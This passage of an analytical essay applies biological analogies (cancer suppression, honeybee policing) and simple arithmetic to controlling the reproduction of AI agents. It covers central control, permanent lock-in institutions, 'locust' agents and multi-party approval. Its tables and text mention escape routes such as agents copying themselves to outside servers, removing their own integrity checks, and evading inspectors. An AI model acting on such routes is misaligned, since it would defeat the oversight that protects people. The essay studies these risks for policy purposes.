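Ågren and colleagues describe several further defences. A cell with damaged DNA can self-destruct, tissues can push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system attacks tumours. Elephants have many more cells than humans but die of cancer less often, perhaps because they carry extra copies of a gene that triggers self-destruction. By analogy, a company that runs a million agents needs stricter controls on each one than a company that runs a thousand.

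AI developers can imitate some of these controls, but important parts are missing.

| Control in organisms | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All cells descend from one egg | Copies of a model have the same weights | Their memories diverge, and rivals use other models |
| Most cells have no descendants outside the body | Companies discard running copies | Some agents may be able to copy themselves to outside servers |
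| Damaged cells destroy themselves | An agent shuts down if its files fail a check | An agent that can edit its files might remove the check |
| Paired chromosomes have equal chances | A lottery for computing power | Companies buy as much as they can afford |
| Animals with weak controls leave fewer offspring | Companies with weak controls lose money | Much of the harm may fall on outsiders |

Cells in a body also share its fate, whereas an AI agent may survive the company that ran it. The closest biological parallel to such an agent is a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils, which spreads from one animal to another and so outlives its hosts. Ågren and colleagues note that being "in the same boat" gives individuals something shared to protect, although it does not prevent conflict. Agents that can leave have less reason to protect what they share.

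### Central control of AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, central control over AI reproduction, so that AI development remains a breeding programme and never becomes an open ecosystem. In their reply to Boudry, they appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

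They compare the situation to the years before Covid-19, when scientists already knew how new animal viruses could reach humans and stricter rules could have limited those routes. The comparison also helps show how complete control must be. If each unauthorised agent would make five copies of itself, inspectors must remove more than 80% of the copies for the population to shrink, and if it would make 50, they must remove more than 98%. A removal rate that is high enough at first might not stay high enough, because imperfect control favours agents that evade it.

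Rana and Singh describe three things regulators could control: whether agents copy themselves, what the copies inherit, and which agents get copied most. They argue that regulators first need a reproducible way to decide which deployments require these controls. Controlling inheritance could make up for some gaps in controlling copying. If every copy started from the same approved memories and instructions and could not pass on changes, an unauthorised copy would still be dangerous, but its descendants would not evolve.

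The precautionary principle is less helpful in deciding who should be in control. An authority that decides which AI systems may exist anywhere would have enormous power, and experts include the abuse of such power among the worst possible outcomes. Honeybees show how policing can benefit one class at another's expense. Workers eat eggs laid by other workers, so the queen is the mother of nearly all the males. Frank points out that this shifts reproduction from the workers to the queen and need not make the colony more productive. A licensing body dominated by one company could likewise block agents made by that company's rivals without making anyone safer.

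### An institution without rivals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought considers a more extreme possibility. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to enforce a set of founding rules for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument depends on several conditions:

- A large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create an institution and let it defend itself, and no rival can match its strength.
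- AI agents that share the institution's goal do all the work it needs to survive, so nobody can bring it down by going on strike or staging a coup.
- These agents keep the same goal over time, with the help of exact copies, frequent tests and resets.
- The institution watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling in space without permission.
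- It meets no outside power that it cannot defeat. Forethought considers alien civilisations the main exception to its argument, but expects any encounter to be billions of years away.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how a stored AI system like the one discussed earlier could both interpret and enforce the founding rules. The founders would make enforcement its goal and give it the power to act. The institution would also reload the original system to check later agents, whose goals might have changed as they learned. Forethought compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

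A lack of rivals also makes it easier to build trustworthy agents. A company in a race may have to release a system before understanding it. A dominant institution could use slower, less capable systems and spend years examining each one, because it could forbid everyone else to use anything better.

As an upper limit on surveillance, Forethought imagines one AI agent watching each person at all times. It estimated in 2022 that hardware roughly comparable to a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. But Forethought reports that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that trend continued, the annual cost after a decade would be between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably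 be enough.

Forethought is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve this by halting growth, new technology and even philosophy. It is less sure that agents would keep their goals, and says it cannot rule out every source of drift. It does not claim that such an institution would be good. The institution might protect basic rights if it left room for democratic votes or moral reflection, but badly chosen rules could make it a permanent catastrophe.

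In the replicator equation, a rule lasts forever if the population contains no rule-breakers, and this institution would try to keep it that way. But the powers would first have to hand over their strength, a larger shift in power than any they had feared before. Forethought suggests that they could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise among them. They would then have to trust that no one had secretly made the system loyal to someone else, since nobody could correct this afterwards.

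### Rivals that want only growth

The case for so much control rests partly on a worry that agents with good aims are at a disadvantage in any open competition. The opposite view is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term the researcher Paul Christiano brought into discussions of AI. Suppose one AI system wants to make people happy and another wants to make paper clips. Both need energy, computers and protection from attack, and they differ only in how they eventually use what they gather. The first can therefore copy whatever the second does to obtain these things.

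Pragmatic enforcers rely on strategy stealing when they put off sharing until they are common enough to share without losing out to rivals. This works because they can delay following their rule. Strategy stealing fails if the rule forbids the successful strategy itself, as a rule against lying might. It also fails if an agent has to protect people who need food and shelter now, or if the agent stops to think while a less careful rival acts.

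The hardest rivals to reach an agreement with are agents that value growth for its own sake, which some writers compare to locusts. Suppose such an agent could travel 1% faster by burning up every galaxy it reached. At 90% of the speed of light, it would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 11 million years before rivals travelling at 89.1%. The paper-clip maker would not want to burn galaxies, because it needs their material for paper clips, so it could agree with the first system that neither would burn anything. The locust would gain nothing from this agreement, just as the selfish farm gains nothing from a promise to share.

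No agent this extreme exists today, and anyone can invent a rival with some advantage in a thought experiment. The worry matters more if selection can produce such agents gradually. A company might at first want money to pay for research, then fund less research than its competitors and so grow faster. If this continued, the most successful companies would be those that wanted money only to make more money.

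If agreement is impossible, the other agents have to stop locusts from being created or growing strong. That could require worldwide limits on new AI systems, reproduction, weapons and settlement in space. Whoever enforced these limits could become a tyrant. Even a well-meaning authority might forbid the wrong things, and a world without competition might stop learning and discovering.

The choice therefore depends on how much open competition would destroy. Suppose a future under good control is worth 100, a tyranny is worth 0, and a future of open competition is worth 80. Control is better only if it has more than an 80% chance of turning out well. If open competition is worth only 10, control is better even with a 20% chance of turning out well.

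### Whether competition produces cooperation

Optimists reply that human values are a product of fierce competition. People who cooperated could defeat people who fought alone, so selection favoured friendship, loyalty and anger at cheats. Competition can also leave many survivors rather than a single ruthless winner. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet many kinds coexist. When one type becomes common, its enemies gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

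On this view, competing AI agents might come to hold values that humans would recognise. To do so, they would need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, repeated encounters, memory of how others behaved and a way to catch cheats. AI agents might meet some of these conditions better than humans do, since they can keep perfect records and may be able to inspect one another's internal workings.

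AI agents might meet other conditions less well. One agent could become stronger than all the rest combined and then have no need to cooperate. Rules such as "do not steal" are also partly shortcuts for people who cannot work out the consequences of every theft. An agent that could work them out might keep the rule only when stealing would not benefit it.

A more serious problem is that this argument explains cooperation only among those with something to offer. Humans cooperate with one another on a vast scale and still keep farm animals in poor conditions, because the animals have nothing to bargain with. If humans had little to offer AI agents, the agents could treat one another fairly and provide nothing to humans.

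Very close cooperation would also bring back the problem of control. AI agents might share their thoughts directly and merge into much larger minds, as single cells once joined to form animals. Such a mind would need defences against parts that began to copy themselves at the expense of the whole.

### Whether defence is easier than attack

Locusts would be less dangerous if they could not take what others already held. Forethought suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. An attacker would have to send its forces across enormous distances, while the defender could prepare at home.

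How much a defensive advantage helps depends on its size. Suppose a peaceful power has 10% of all resources and a hostile one has 90%. If each unit of defence can stop five units of attack, the peaceful power needs 18% of all resources to hold out, more than it has. If each unit can stop 20, it needs 4.5%, nearly half of its own resources, and if each can stop 100, it needs only 0.9%. Defence therefore protects a small power only if the defensive advantage is greater than the ratio of the hostile power's resources to its own.

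There are reasons for doubt even in space. The most productive structures there might be large and fragile, and some physicists take seriously the possibility of a process that would destroy everything it reached. Easy defence would also make the first claims permanent, so everyone would have a reason to rush to make them. On Earth, AI companies' rivals can attack their data centres with missiles or by hacking, so a settlement among the companies cannot rely on distance.

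### Central and decentralised enforcement

Central control requires a dominant institution that can manage without everyone else, whereas enforcement by refusing to trade works, on Chassang's account, only while agents need one another to produce.

A small change to the farm economy shows where trade refusal stops working. Suppose a selfish farm that nobody will trade with can still produce a fraction g of a normal harvest alone. It invests all of that, while an enforcer surrounded by other enforcers invests 1 − s of a full harvest. The selfish farm grows faster if

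g > 1 − s

If the rule takes half of the beer, the enforcers lose once an outcast can produce more than half of a normal harvest by itself. If the rule takes 10%, they lose only once the outcast can produce more than 90%. As agents become more self-sufficient, this method can therefore maintain only lighter rules.

Attempts at central control could speed up that failure. If governments put all advanced computing in a few facilities to make it easier to supervise, whoever ran those facilities would depend less on others. Spreading the computing among many owners preserves their need for one another but makes unauthorised copies harder to find.

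Living things suggest a compromise in which control is thorough but not central. Nearly every cell can destroy itself, and many different genes suppress a chromosome that spreads at the expense of the others. For AI, separate parties could own the chips, the power supply and the data centres, and an agent could reproduce only with the consent of enough of them. Each party would then hold something the others needed, as the barley and hops farms do.

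Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can approve a new system. If each party has a 10% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three are corrupt, compared with 10% for a single controller. The 0.9% figure assumes the parties become corrupt independently, which is unlikely if all five rely on the same AI model for advice. Three honest parties could also conspire to keep out a competitor, and the arrangement would end if one party learned to make its own chips, power and data centres.
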